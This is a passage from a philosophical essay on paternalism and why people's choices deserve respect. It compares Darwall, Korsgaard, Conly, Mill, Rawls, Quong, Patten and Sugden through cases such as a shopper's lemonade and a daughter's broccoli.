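The difference matters when a doctor learns that a patient's choice depended on how the information was presented. Begon mentions that people are more willing to have an operation when told that 90 per cent of patients survive for five years than when told that 10 per cent die. If a patient's will is one consideration among others, the doctor should give it less weight on learning this. If it is structurally decisive, the doctor isn't weighing it against other considerations, so it can't lose weight. The doctor may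 well have a duty to explain the figures both ways and ask again, but the patient still decides.

Groll's view is stricter than Darwall's. In the broccoli article, Darwall says only that a valid demand gives others a distinctive reason to comply, without saying how strong that reason is. A serious enough danger might outweigh it. On Groll's view, the danger a competent person's decision poses to himself would not count against the decision at all.

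### Habits and past purchases

A demand has to be addressed to someone. When the shopper puts the can on the counter and holds out his money, he is asking the shopkeeper to sell it to him, and that is enough to address a claim. His purchases last month may be good evidence of what he likes, but in making them he was not telling anyone what to do today. Suppose the shopkeeper has noticed that the shopper always buys lemonade on hot days, and so opens a can and charges him for it as he walks in. The shopkeeper could not say that he was respecting the shopper's choice.

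People who have said nothing can still be protected. Stern explains that, on Darwall's theory, an obligation exists if someone could legitimately demand that it be met, whether or not anyone does. Slave owners, for example, wronged the people they enslaved even where nobody dared to object. Darwall also thinks that ignoring the daughter's preferences and values would be disrespectful, so they give her parents reasons even before she mentions broccoli.

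These points fit together if we distinguish the duty to let someone decide from what she decides. The daughter's parents owe her the decision about her dinner even while she is asleep upstairs. She has so often left broccoli on her plate that they know what she is likely to say, but they still have to let her decide. Groll gives the example of a doctor who operates before the patient regains consciousness, for fear that the patient will refuse. The doctor wrongs the patient even if the patient would have agreed, because he took away the patient's chance to answer.

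This also shows which part of the ground is exposed to instability. The duty to let the daughter decide doesn't vary with her appetite, and only the content of her decision does. (If she demands broccoli at noon and forbids it at one, her parents face a further problem about which demand to follow.)

### Korsgaard's first-personal alternative

Christine Korsgaard agrees that people have this kind of authority but thinks Darwall is wrong about where it comes from. In *Autonomy and the Second Person Within* (2007), she argues that authority over oneself comes first. A person who feels tempted to do something can ask whether the temptation gives her a reason to act. In answering, she makes a law for herself and becomes answerable to herself for following it. She does not need anyone else's demands to discover this authority, because the second person she answers to is already within her.

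Darwall's standpoint, by contrast, seems optional to Korsgaard, who imagines someone who never holds anyone responsible or resents anything. Darwall replies that this is psychologically very difficult, and that even Stalin felt resentment, but he concedes that the difficulty doesn't show that we ought to see one another from this standpoint. Korsgaard also imagines an officer and a soldier who both believe that rank by itself warrants obedience. They seem able to give and take orders as reasons without supposing that they are equals. If so, the practice of making demands does not lead everyone who takes part in it to accept that people have equal dignity.

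The case of the officer and the soldier poses a serious difficulty for the argument that Schaab reconstructs, because the two share a standpoint, but not an equal one. Darwall could say that the soldier must be able to judge for himself whether rank warrants the order, and that in this respect he and the officer are equals. But this equality is limited, and it is not obvious how it would support a right to choose one's own dinner.

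Korsgaard acknowledges that her alternative also has a gap. On her account alone, the parents would owe it to themselves to treat their daughter properly. She accepts that second-personal reasons are needed to explain why they owe it to their daughter. This part of Darwall's theory explains why the daughter in particular may complain, and why an apology to the neighbours would not be enough. Someone could therefore take the source of authority from Korsgaard and the account of owing from Darwall. Neither depends on whether the daughter's tastes are stable.

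### Whose demand is it?

Another objection is that Darwall himself fails to explain what we owe to individuals. Schaab describes two kinds of authority in Darwall's theory. A person to whom others owe a duty has individual authority, so she can waive the duty and resent its violation. Everyone has representative authority as a member of the moral community, so anyone can blame the parents for their nagging, but not release them from their duty. Darwall holds that individual authority presupposes representative authority, because the daughter can hold her parents to account only if their conduct is wrong from a standpoint that everyone can share.

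Critics reply that this makes the daughter's objection redundant. If the parents' duty rests on a demand that the whole moral community makes, her objection only repeats that demand. Parents who stopped nagging because the community demanded it would still be overlooking her.

This is partly right. Darwall's theory does make her claim depend on something more general, which will dissatisfy anyone who thinks that her say-so is the ultimate source of the duty. But the theory still gives her alone the power to release her parents from that duty. If she agrees to have broccoli, they do nothing wrong by serving it to her, and the neighbours can't agree on her behalf. This power to change what other people may do is the important one for a theory of why choices matter.

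Some of Kant's interpreters worry, conversely, that Darwall gives demands too much power. Oliver Sensen objects that, for Kant, making a claim does not by itself create an obligation, since the claim binds only if it could hold as a universal law. Schaab answers that Darwall agrees, because he holds that a demand is valid only if people could make it of one another from the shared standpoint. Darwall's moral community is also an ideal, like Kant's idea of a realm in which every rational being makes laws for all, and not a group of actual people.

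Schaab's reading makes Darwall's theory more plausible, but it also means that the shopper cannot create a duty just by demanding something. His demand that others not take his drink easily passes the test, but a demand that they buy him one probably does not, at least when he can afford his own. The theory supports a firm duty not to interfere, but leaves the duty to help much less certain.

### Conly's reply to the charge of disrespect

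Conly (2013) argues in *Against Autonomy* that paternalism need not insult anyone. She says that people value liberty because they think of themselves as rational agents well suited to running their own lives, and that psychology has shown they often are not. In her view, it isn't disrespectful to estimate someone's abilities accurately and respond accordingly, and paternalism doesn't rank some people above others, because everyone shares these weaknesses. Begon reports Peter de Marneffe's related point that judging someone's reasoning to be imperfect may imply only that he makes the kinds of mistake everybody makes, and that governments act on such judgements whenever they set speed limits.

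This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the insult lies in a low opinion of the other person. According to the philosopher David Enoch, believing that someone will choose badly is not disrespectful if the evidence shows it, but acting on that belief is wrong when the person's autonomy gives us a reason to disregard it. The broccoli case supports Enoch. Even if the parents had a high opinion of their daughter and freely admitted that they eat badly themselves, she could still tell them to mind their own business.

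Conly considers a similar example, in which adults don't want their parents even to buy their clothes. She observes that parents have different values and don't understand what their children want. On this account, adults resent the help because their parents are likely to make a mistake. Darwall tests this explanation by asking us to suppose that the parents might be right about the broccoli. If the daughter would still have a complaint, a fear of mistakes can't be the only reason for it.

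Shared fallibility also supports the parents less than it supports Conly's own proposal. She wants elected governments, rather than individuals, to correct people's choices, through laws such as a ban on cigarettes that bind everyone alike, including the people who vote for them. Parents who press broccoli on their daughter are not submitting to a common rule. Conly adds, plausibly, that people often judge better when they are not the ones facing the temptation. This gives the daughter a reason to ask for advice, but it doesn't entitle her parents to insist, just as skill doesn't entitle the expert cook to insist.

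Conly has a stronger case when the stakes are high. If a man were about to drink antifreeze, thinking it was a sports drink, and refused to believe your warning, she would grab his arm, and so would nearly everyone. Darwall could say that the man isn't choosing to drink antifreeze, but Conly thinks many smokers are in a similar position, since they know the risks without fully taking them in. She could also grant that a smoker has a claim to decide for himself and argue that the risk of lung cancer outweighs it. Darwall's argument doesn't rule this out, because he leaves open how much weight such claims have. Much less is at stake with a can of lemonade, so even a modest claim is enough to require the friend to give it back.

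## Mill's case for a life of one's own choosing

Darwall's daughter is entitled to refuse her broccoli whether or not refusing does her any good. For a utilitarian like John Stuart Mill, the good it does has to matter. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argues that people benefit from running their own lives even if someone else could have chosen better things for them.

Mill also uses the best-judge argument and warns that governments will abuse any power to protect people from themselves. David Brink, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, separates both arguments from Mill's case for individuality, because neither counts against paternalism when it does benefit someone. Chapter III of *On Liberty*, on individuality, contains three arguments that might count against paternalism even then.

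### Choosing as exercise

Mill argues that people exercise perception, judgement and even moral preference only when they make a choice, and that these faculties, like muscles, improve only with use. Someone who plans his own life has to observe, look ahead, gather materials for his decision, make it, and then have the self-control to stick to it. If he lets the world plan it for him, he needs only the "ape-like" faculty of imitation. He may well end up on a good path and out of harm's way, but Mill asks what he would then be worth as a human being.

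Mill's argument that choosing exercises people's mental qualities doesn't require them to have good preferences. A shopper could learn something from thinking over a purchase that turns out to be a mistake, and bad choosers may have the most to gain from practice. But they have to put some thought into the choice. Mill says people exercise these qualities in proportion to how much of their conduct they settle by their own judgement and feelings, so a purchase that involves neither gives them no practice.

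Oddly, the argument can favour making choices harder. A shop assistant who asked the shopper whether he really wanted something so sweet would exercise the shopper's faculties more than one who silently took his money.

### A way of living that is one's own

Mill also says that if a person has a tolerable amount of common sense and experience, his own way of laying out his life is best "because it is his own mode", even if it is not the best in itself. He compares lives to boots, which fit only if they are made to measure or the customer has a whole warehouse to choose from. People differ at least as much in mind as in the shape of their feet, and a way of life that keeps one person's faculties in good order can crush another's.

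Mill's boots analogy suggests that a life is good for a person if it suits his nature, and that his choices matter because they help him find one that does. For his choices to help, his preferences must be fairly good, or at least better than those custom would supply. The analogy also leaves room for experts, since a bootmaker may know more about fit than the customer does. Mill's phrase "his own mode" suggests instead that living by one's own plan has a value that living by a better plan from outside would lack. Steven Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, calls this kind of value adverbial, because it lies in how a person lives. On this reading, the person's preferences must be his own but need not be good.

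Wall borrows an idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick that helps show when this is most plausible. Goods such as knowledge and achievement may have no single correct ranking. If so, two people can balance them differently without either making a mistake, and each expresses his individuality in the pattern he settles on. Nobody could have chosen better for him, because no other balance was better. The shopper, torn between thirst and his dislike of sweet drinks, may have been in this position on a very small scale, though a choice about one can of lemonade expresses little individuality.

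Mill's standard of "tolerable" common sense is easy to meet. An adult with ordinary sense and experience may still reach for whatever is at eye level, so the evidence about framing disqualifies hardly anyone. But in the first chapter Mill excludes people who still need others to look after them, as well as whole societies he calls "backward", for which he accepts despotism as long as it improves them. Any reason for respecting choices that depends on competence risks such exclusions, because somebody has to decide who is competent.

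### Experiments in living

Mill also argues that the way to find out what a mode of life is worth is to let someone try it. He admits that few of these experiments will improve on established practice, but says everyone depends on those few to introduce new practices and to keep the old ones from becoming mechanical. He thinks that where public opinion is oppressive, merely refusing to conform is a service to others.

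This argument holds even when people's preferences are bad, because others can learn from a commune that fails. It depends on people trying different things and on somebody being able to see the results. The shopper's purchase contributes almost nothing to this learning, and a great many purchases like it would not contribute much more. Mill observes that fashions in clothes change once or twice a year, but everybody changes together. He takes this to show that people aren't following any idea of beauty, since the whole world would not adopt the same idea at one moment and drop it at the next. Shoppers who start buying lemonade when it is moved up a shelf are changing in much the same way.

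The argument also values the shopper's freedom partly for what other people learn from it, so it seems to lose force once they have learned it. After many thousands of smokers have fallen ill, one more adds little to anyone's knowledge. Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, suggests a partial answer. He discusses the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's reading of Mill, which treats Mill's own life as the model experiment, and remarks on how first-personal this makes the idea. Mill's father raised him on Bentham's principles, and at twenty he fell into a depression from which, by his own account, poetry helped him recover. If each person has to find out what suits him, other people's results don't make his own trial redundant, but he will learn little from it unless he reflects on how it went.

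### Custom, character and the shelf

Mill writes that "he who does anything because it is the custom, makes no choice." If that is right, someone who buys a drink because of where it was placed may not have made a choice either. The shopper chose in Grill's sense, since he believed he could have walked past. Mill asks for more, because he wants people to get practice in "discerning or in desiring what is best".

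The philosopher C. L. Ten explains in a chapter on The Victorian Web that Mill objects only to blind submission to custom, not to custom itself. A person who considers a customary way of life and decides that it suits him has made a choice, but a rebel who rejects it without thought has not. The test is whether he considered the option, wherever it came from. The shopper did fairly well by that test, since he found the decision hard. Mill's conformists do much worse, because it never occurs to them to have any inclination except for what is customary. The shopper already had competing desires, and the shelf only tipped the balance between them.

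Mill cares about where desires come from. He says that a person has a character only if his desires and impulses are his own, meaning that they express his nature as his own cultivation has developed it. Otherwise he has no more character than a steam engine. Mill takes this ideal from the Prussian writer Wilhelm von Humboldt, who contrasted the harmonious development of a person's powers with "vague and transient desires", which seem to include a sudden wish for lemonade.

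It would be too strict to disqualify every desire that has an outside cause. Macleod's *Mill on Autonomy* shows that Mill could not do so, because he thought that society forms character. He thought people should follow a "second nature", which upbringing and education build on the original one. Macleod finds two methods in Mill for telling good influences from bad ones. A person can compare himself with people who live differently, or use psychology to work out how he came by a desire. Mill thought that wholly artificial associations tend to dissolve under this kind of analysis.

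If the shopper stops wanting the drink when someone tells him about the shelf, the desire was probably never part of his character, but it may have been if he shrugs and says he was thirsty.

The method works better for larger matters. Imagine a woman who became a nurse because the nursing stall was nearest the door at a careers fair. Ten years later, she may want to nurse for reasons that the stall's position does nothing to undermine. Her career began by chance, but her character has developed around it. A can of lemonade is unlikely to shape anyone's character in this way, so it is hard to defend the purchase as an expression of character.

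### Practice over a lifetime

A follower of Mill could reply that a single purchase is the wrong thing to assess. Wall points out that, for Mill, nobody realises individuality in one decision, however momentous. Macleod likewise takes the ideal to be the development of a whole person. Someone learning the piano has to play wrong notes, and wouldn't learn to play if the teacher pressed the right key every time. In the same way, a friend who took away every ill-judged can would leave the shopper with no practice in resisting temptation or finding out what he likes. Mill says that giving in to such restraint "dulls and blunts the whole nature".

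This reply does not cover choices that involve no judgement, because they give no practice however many of them a person makes.

The best way to fill the gap is to point out that onlookers can't easily tell thoughtful choices from thoughtless ones. A purchase that someone thought about looks the same from outside as one that depended only on where the product was shelved. Anyone who tried to correct only the thoughtless purchases would also interrupt many thoughtful ones, and this is a good reason to protect both kinds.

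Mill's argument is a reason to protect a customer's response to a shop display, but not the display itself. It gives little support to a shopkeeper who designs displays to catch people when they aren't thinking. Wall observes that some enticing options predictably lead people away from their plans, so adding them can leave people with less control over their lives. He also thinks that people need to be open to options that might change their plans, so removing every temptation would be a mistake too.

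### A policy of leaving people alone

If what matters is a whole life, then taking one can from the shopper barely harms his development, so his friend's duty to leave the can alone must rest on something other than the value of this particular choice. Macleod distinguishes Mill's goal, a self-governed life, from the rule Mill proposes for securing it, that nobody should interfere with conduct that mainly concerns the person himself. The friend should follow the rule because people develop better in a society that has it.

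Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, says one can oppose paternalism either because a policy of permitting it does more harm than good in the long run, or because it violates a right of autonomy whatever its consequences. Mill makes the first argument. He also talks about rights, but Brink explains that for Mill a right is something society ought to defend a person in having, and the only reason he gives for defending it is general utility. So on Mill's view, if the shopper's friend takes the can, he may complain that she broke a useful rule, whereas on Darwall's view his complaint would be that she ignored his authority.

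This difference affects what the rule covers. Brink argues that Mill defends certain basic liberties rather than liberty in general. These include the liberty of tastes and pursuits, but Brink ranks liberties by how much they contribute to deciding what sort of person to be, so choosing a profession ranks well above driving without a seat belt. Choosing lemonade is surely closer to the seat belt. Mill also makes an exception for people who want to sell themselves into slavery, because that decision would end all the later choosing that makes liberty valuable.

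Mill's rule is also more permissive than Darwall's. It forbids force and the moral coercion of public opinion, but Mill explicitly allows reasoning, persuading and even entreating. He would let the daughter's parents keep urging her to eat broccoli, whereas Darwall would have them stop.

Ten argues that Mill's rule forbids stifling one person's individuality to encourage several other people's, however valuable individuality is. Stifling a person's individuality harms him, whereas people who fail to develop their own do no harm to others, so preventing their failure can't justify the interference.

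Even so, a rule justified by its results is open to revision. Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, objects that utilitarian arguments can establish only a presumption against interfering with people for their own good, not the absolute ban Mill wanted. Framed choices are an example. If someone found a cheap and reliable way to identify purchases made without thought, a rule with an exception for them might do more good than Mill's.

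### Happiness or individuality for its own sake

How worrying this is depends partly on why Mill values individuality, which his readers disagree about. Macleod accepts that individuality is a genuine end, which people can pursue directly, but thinks its contribution to happiness justifies it. Some lines in *On Liberty* seem to give individuality value independent of happiness, but Macleod reads them in light of Mill's other work, where he overwhelmingly treats happiness as the ultimate test.

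Ten thinks that Mill values individuality both for its results and as an end in itself. His best evidence is that Mill knew many people strongly desire conformity, yet didn't value individuality any less because of it. A utilitarian who cared only about satisfying desires would have to give weight to that desire. Brink takes Mill to hold that happiness consists partly in exercising one's capacity to deliberate, so self-government is part of living well. But he denies that Mill treats the liberties themselves as valuable in every case, since Mill withholds them from children.

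If individuality is only a means to happiness, evidence that people choose badly counts directly against leaving them free to choose, because the worse they choose, the less happiness that freedom brings them. The Victorian jurist James Fitzjames Stephen pressed a similar objection in 1873. Gray reports in *Mill* that Stephen was himself a utilitarian who thought the theory led naturally towards authority rather than liberty. One reply is that people care about how they come to choose as well as what they get. Dold and Lewis argue in *A neglected topos in behavioural normative economics* that people value a sense of agency. If the shopper would mind losing that sense, even someone who cares only about happiness has a reason to leave the can alone.

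Brink's reading offers more protection, because a benefit that bypasses a person's judgement leaves out part of what makes his life go well. He concedes that this makes successful paternalism much harder but not impossible. It is hardest where the person's own judgement is most involved, as with a career or a religion. The shopper who bought a drink because of its place on the shelf used very little judgement, so a fairly modest gain in health could outweigh the loss from bypassing it.

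## State neutrality between ways of living

Not everyone admires a self-chosen life. A monk who has vowed to obey his abbot, for example, may think Mill misunderstood what matters. In *Justice as Fairness* (1985), John Rawls argues that liberalism would become one more "sectarian doctrine" if governments based their authority on Mill's ideal of individuality or Kant's ideal of autonomy. He wants a defence of liberty that the monk could also accept.

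Many liberals conclude that the state should be neutral between conceptions of the good, or people's views of what makes a life worth living. Rawls says such a conception usually includes a "more or less determinate" scheme of ends that a person values for their own sake, loyalties to other people and groups, and a religious or philosophical outlook that explains why those ends and loyalties matter.

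### The argument for neutrality

In outline, the argument runs:

1. Citizens are free and equal.
2. They disagree about what makes a life worth living, and many of them do so reasonably.
3. The state backs its laws with force, so it owes citizens a justification in terms they can accept.
4. Nobody can expect reasonable people to accept, as grounds for coercing them, that their way of living is worse than someone else's.
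5. So the state may not rest its laws on that claim.

Rawls explains the first step by appeal to two "moral powers". One is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The other is the capacity to form, revise and rationally pursue a conception of the good. Citizens are free because they have these powers, and equal because they have them to the degree needed for full cooperation, so being better at planning one's life doesn't make someone more of a citizen.

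The second step doesn't assume that all views are equally true. *Political Liberalism* (Rawls 2005) traces reasonable disagreement to the "burdens of judgement", such as the difficulty of weighing different kinds of evidence and value. A Catholic can think her Protestant neighbours mistaken without thinking them unreasonable. Rawls holds that it would then be unreasonable for her to use political power to suppress their religion.

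The argument depends most on its third step, which liberals defend in different ways. Charles Larmore (2005), in *Respect for Persons*, says that political liberalism calls for people to set aside many of their deepest convictions when they settle the terms of their common life, but that it has its own moral basis in respect for persons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains that, for Larmore, persons are beings who can think and act for reasons, so anyone who wants to coerce them must offer principles that are as justifiable to them as to himself.

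The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin appealed to equality instead. He argued in his 1978 essay "Liberalism" that a government fails to treat citizens as equals if it favors one view of the good life, whether because officials think that view is better or because more people hold it. Dworkin also suggested that a natural right to equal concern and respect underlies Rawls's theory. Rawls called the suggestion ingenious but preferred to start from the idea of society as fair cooperation between free and equal citizens, an idea he took to be implicit in democratic culture.

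Michael Sandel's review of *Political Liberalism* raises the worry that a state that avoids moral controversy might be unable to condemn slavery. His example is Stephen Douglas, who in the 1850s wanted the federal government to take no position on whether slavery was wrong. Rawls can reply that slavery contradicts the first step of the argument, so neutrality never extended to it. This is a good reply, but it shows that neutrality follows from a moral view, and people who reject that view have no reason to accept neutrality.

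### Neutral reasons and unequal effects

Suppose a government taxes sugary drinks to recover what it spends on dentistry. The tax makes life more expensive for people who love lemonade but not for people who love tea, so its effects are not neutral. Its justification is neutral, because it doesn't assume that tea drinkers live better. If the government had imposed the same tax to wean people off pleasures it considered vulgar, the justification would not be neutral either.

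Alan Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality*, explains why few liberals ask the state to affect all ways of living equally. Even basic liberties have unequal effects, because a dull and unpopular sect will lose more members where they are free to leave than where the law stops them. Liberals don't think anyone should compensate the sect for this.

Patten thinks neutral justification has the opposite fault, because it permits too much. Legislators might establish the majority religion only because they expect this to give the state more authority, without any opinion about whether the religion is true. The policy plainly isn't neutral, even though their reason for it is. Patten therefore proposes neutrality of treatment, which requires the state to accommodate rival conceptions of the good equally. A council that opens a field to any team sport treats cricket and softball players equally, even if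 so few people want to play cricket that they never get a game. He regards neutrality of treatment as a weighty reason that other considerations can sometimes outweigh.

### Quong on doubting people's abilities

A government could accept all of a citizen's aims in life and still think he is very bad at achieving them. If it made decisions for him for that reason, it would not be judging his way of living to be worse than anyone else's, so a principle of neutral justification would not obviously forbid this.

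Jonathan Quong's account of paternalism does cover such cases. As Begon reports it, an act is paternalistic if the agent is trying to advance another person's welfare, interests or values in a decision that person faces, and is motivated by a negative judgement about that person's ability to make the decision well, assuming he has the relevant information. The judgement may concern his reasoning, willpower or control of his emotions.

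The clause about information matters for the shopper, who through no fault of his own doesn't know that the height of the shelf affects him. It isn't paternalistic for a friend to tell him about this effect, but it is paternalistic for the shopkeeper to hide the lemonade because he thinks the shopper is weak-willed.

Quong thinks paternalistic acts are presumptively wrong because they deny people's moral status. A paternalist treats an adult as if he lacked, at least temporarily, the ability to plan, revise and rationally pursue his own conception of the good. That ability is the second of Rawls's two moral powers, and it is part of what makes someone a free and equal citizen. The paternalist also trusts his own abilities while doubting the other person's, and so treats that person as an inferior.

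Conly's point that everyone makes mistakes answers only the charge of superiority. An official who admits that he would have bought the lemonade too does not claim to be better than the shopper, but Quong can say that the official still treats the shopper as unable to run his own life.

But it is doubtful that intervening treats the shopper as unable to pursue a conception of the good. Someone can think he is bad at resisting displays without doubting that ability, just as a driver can misjudge a corner without having lost the ability to drive. Quong's argument is much more convincing for large interventions, such as a government choosing people's careers for them because they choose badly.

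Minor cases may still involve a smaller failure of respect. *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia, argues that once an adult is above a basic threshold of competence, overriding him for his own good shows less respect than letting him make his own mistakes. This holds even if outside pressures leave him little independence in the choice. The entry allows that intervening may still be right on balance, though something is lost.

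Volberg (2015) objects in *Implications of Paternalism and Buck-passing* that Quong's account makes impossible demands if people also have a duty to reduce wrongdoing in the world. Well-meaning distrust is so common among friends and relatives that nobody could prevent much of it. Quong could avoid this objection by adopting Darwall's view that each person has a duty not to act disrespectfully, rather than a duty to minimise disrespect.

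### An unstable snack and an unstable religion

Neutrality restricts the state's reasons, so it doesn't require citizens to have coherent preferences. Suppose customers at a town hall cafeteria take chocolate or bananas depending on which is at the front. If the manager puts the bananas there because she thinks a disciplined life is better than a self-indulgent one, her reason is not neutral, even if her customers' preferences are unstable. If she puts them there because they spoil sooner, her reason is neutral whatever her customers' preferences are like.

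Neutrality gives the customers little protection, because a snack rarely matters to anyone's conception of the good unless the person is fasting or keeps religious dietary laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes commitments central to a person's identity from peripheral ones, and notes that an argument for neutrality based on respect for people's identities doesn't cover the peripheral ones. The manager could also appeal to health, which nearly everyone values, and some versions of neutrality let the state promote undisputed goods. If she does wrong in moving the bananas for the customers' own good, Quong's objection explains why better than neutrality does.

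A woman who moves to a new city might join the Methodist chapel on her street, when she would have joined the Catholics if she had rented a flat across the river. Much religious belief depends on setting in this way. Mill remarked that the causes that make a man an Anglican in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. Few people would conclude that the government may therefore choose the woman's church. The accident of her address also doesn't show that she lacks Rawls's second moral power, the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, since she may go on to live as a Methodist for forty years.

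A man who converts back and forth every few months is harder to fit into Rawls's account, because pursuing a conception of the good takes time. Yet Rawls says that citizens who convert keep the same basic rights and property, and can make the same claims as before, except those that depended on their old religion. Saul of Tarsus became a very different man on the road to Damascus, but his standing as a citizen would not have changed. This reasoning does not limit how many times a person can convert.

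When Rawls says that citizens can revise their conceptions of the good "on reasonable and rational grounds", he is describing a capacity they have, not a test for each conversion. A change of address is hardly such a ground for changing one's religion, but a test would require officials to question converts about their motives, which religious liberty is meant to prevent. Others would have reason to doubt that a person had the capacity at all only if his convictions changed so fast that he could never act on any of them.

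The frequent convert is a harder case for arguments that rest on respect for people's views. One demanding standard, which the encyclopedia takes from Joshua Cohen, is that a conception of the good merits respect only if its adherents are "stably disposed to affirm it" as they learn more and reflect. The frequent convert fails this test. He passes Martha Nussbaum's looser one, which covers anything that comes from a person's effort to find meaning in life. But people with quite irrational beliefs pass it too, and it is then hard to explain how protecting their beliefs shows respect for their capacity to reason.

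Rawls's argument from citizenship avoids this difficulty because it supports a person's liberty to worship regardless of what he believes or how firmly. Rawls also denies that claims of justice are weightier when people's desires are more intense, so a lukewarm believer has as much right to attend chapel as a fervent one. Patten's neutrality of treatment also avoids the difficulty, since the council can open its field to every sport without knowing which one a wavering resident would rather play.

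### Who has to be neutral

Rawls's principles apply to what he calls the basic structure, meaning a society's main political, social and economic institutions. They constrain private associations only indirectly. A church has to tolerate people who leave it, but its priests may preach that everyone else lives badly. A shopkeeper may also sell only herbal tea because he thinks people who drink it live better.

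George Sher, a critic of neutrality, argues that governments may promote good ways of living as legitimately as private people may. Patten replies that fairness gives governments a reason to be neutral that does not apply to individuals in the same way. In his example, a council uses general taxation to build an expensive lacrosse facility and offers nothing comparable to people with other interests. Anyone is free to take up lacrosse, but residents who don't care for it have less money left for their own aims. By contrast, a shopkeeper who promotes herbal tea does so at his own expense, and his customers can go elsewhere.

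That contrast weakens when customers have nowhere else to go. People therefore disagree about whether neutrality should extend to companies with great power over people's lives, including AI companies. Quong's objection doesn't depend on the answer, because his definition of paternalism covers friends and shopkeepers as well as governments.

Neutrality also allows the state to help people pursue their own ends. It can justify a public helpline for smokers who want to quit without claiming that smokers live worse lives than other people. Offering the helpline need not express distrust either, since callers decide for themselves that they need help.

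This kind of help is harder to give when a person's ends vary with the setting. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, notes that neutrality can be a reason to defer to people's views of their own interests even if those views are sometimes wrong. She defends a method devised by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, which works in two stages:

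1. Discard only choices that are clearly mistaken. A vegetarian with a sweet tooth might pass over a mince pie because he wrongly thinks that it contains meat.
2. Look at how the remaining choices agree or conflict. If a customer never takes liquorice wherever it is placed, conclude that the alternatives serve her interests better. If she takes chocolate or bananas depending on their position, leave it open which is better for her.

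On this method, the cafeteria manager could replace the liquorice and say truthfully that she was serving the customer's own ends. She could not say the same about moving the bananas. (Sugden goes further and stops ranking the snacks at all, asking only whether people have more opportunity to get what they want.)

### The perfectionist objection

Perfectionists believe that the state may promote good ways of living and discourage bad ones. According to the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics (2022), contemporary perfectionists generally don't want the state to promote a religion. Joseph Raz argues that valuable ways of living need political support, and that many parts of a culture that people cherish might not survive if the state were strictly neutral. A perfectionist might point to an opera house that would close without its subsidy.

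Perfectionists also deny that respect for persons requires neutrality. They argue that a person is distinct from his current opinions, which he can revise when he meets better arguments. On this view, a government that favours a better way of living, and publicly explains why it is better, appeals to its citizens' ability to reason. Unstable preferences seem to strengthen this objection. If someone would have held a different view had he lived somewhere else, it is hard to see why the state should treat the view he holds as beyond criticism.

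Nussbaum replies that people's doctrines are so deeply part of their search for meaning that when the state disparages those doctrines, it marks the people who hold them as less worthy than other citizens. This argument is persuasive for religion but much less so for choices of snacks, and it may not even apply to the frequent convert if he has no deep attachment to any faith.

Patten's argument from fairness is a better reply because it doesn't depend on whether people's views are good or were formed in a good way. He can grant that the government is right about opera and has explained itself respectfully. Citizens still have an interest in living by the conceptions of the good that they hold, and taxing them to support someone else's leaves them less able to do so. The woman who became a Methodist because of where she rented a flat has this interest as much as anyone. Patten gives religious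 commitments particular weight, so hindering hers would require a very strong justification. But his reason for neutrality can be outweighed, so he can't rule out a modest subsidy for the opera.

Perfectionists can accept a restricted form of neutrality. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a principle that a state that promotes the good should still be neutral between ideals that reason cannot rank. Small changes in setting may matter most when neither option is clearly better, so the principle could cover many important choices that depend on context, such as one between two worthwhile careers. But it does not protect the shopper if lemonade is worse for him than water, and a perfectionist government could tax lemonade for that reason.

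## Sugden's defence of satisfying wants as they arise

Sugden thinks a shopper can have reason to want to be able to buy a can of lemonade whenever he feels like one, even if the feeling depends on the height of the shelf where it is displayed. A perfectionist can defend a tax on lemonade by pointing out that water is better for the shopper. Sugden would not dispute that, but his argument rests on what the shopper himself has reason to want. He designed his theory for people without coherent preferences, so he doesn't have to show that the shopper's preferences are really stable.

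### Advice to citizens

Sugden is a contractarian, which means that he looks for arrangements that each person can value from their own point of view, and so could agree to. He addresses citizens separately, so nobody has to judge what is best for society as a whole. Other economists often address their policy advice to an imaginary planner who weighs up everyone's good and picks the best result overall.

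In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden defends his 2018 book by comparing himself to a financial adviser. A 30-year-old client choosing a pension doesn't know whether she will spend it on a world cruise, on care if she develops dementia, or on finding homes for stray dogs. The adviser can still tell her that a larger pension is better for her, other things being equal, because it will let her do more of whatever she wants by then. He doesn't have to judge what matters in her life.

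The theory also needs the psychological claim that people can steadily value satisfying unsteady wants. Sugden says that his own preference for the drink would not last if it were moved to another shelf, but that after experience and reflection he still thinks it is good to be able to satisfy such preferences. A critic may ask why it should matter to him to get something he has no reason to want. He declines to give a further reason. For a contractarian, it is enough that people do value this and can say what they value without contradicting themselves.

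An example in Sugden (2018), *Paternalism and Entrepreneurship*, makes the claim easier to believe. On Friday he hears that Saturday will be sunny and plans to weed the flower beds. On Saturday he feels the warmth, drives to the beach instead and eats crab sandwiches at a café. The café has enough crab because its owner read the same forecast and guessed that people would change their minds. Few people would look back on such a day and wish that somebody had held them to the weeding. (The example is kinder to Sugden than the shelf is, since sunshine is a reason to go to the beach and the height of a shelf is no reason to buy a drink.)

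It is less clear how this leads to a duty. Critics took Sugden to be claiming that people's choices deserve respect whatever they are. He replies that whether they do is a question for a moral observer, and that he is only advising citizens about their own interests. If citizens accept his advice, they have reason to instruct public officials, who act as their agents, to judge policies by the opportunities they create. So his theory binds only officials, and only if citizens agree to it. It doesn't give the shopper a complaint against a friend who takes his can, or oblige the shopkeeper to sell, although a shopkeeper who wants to make money usually will, and a customer he turns away can try another shop.

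### The opportunity criterion

Sugden (2004), in *The Opportunity Criterion*, first set out the standard he wants officials to use. One set of options is at least as good for a person as another if it contains everything in the other set and more. A shop that sells apples, oranges and pears is at least as good for its customers as one that sells only apples and oranges. Nobody needs to know which fruit the customers prefer, or whether they will prefer the same one tomorrow.

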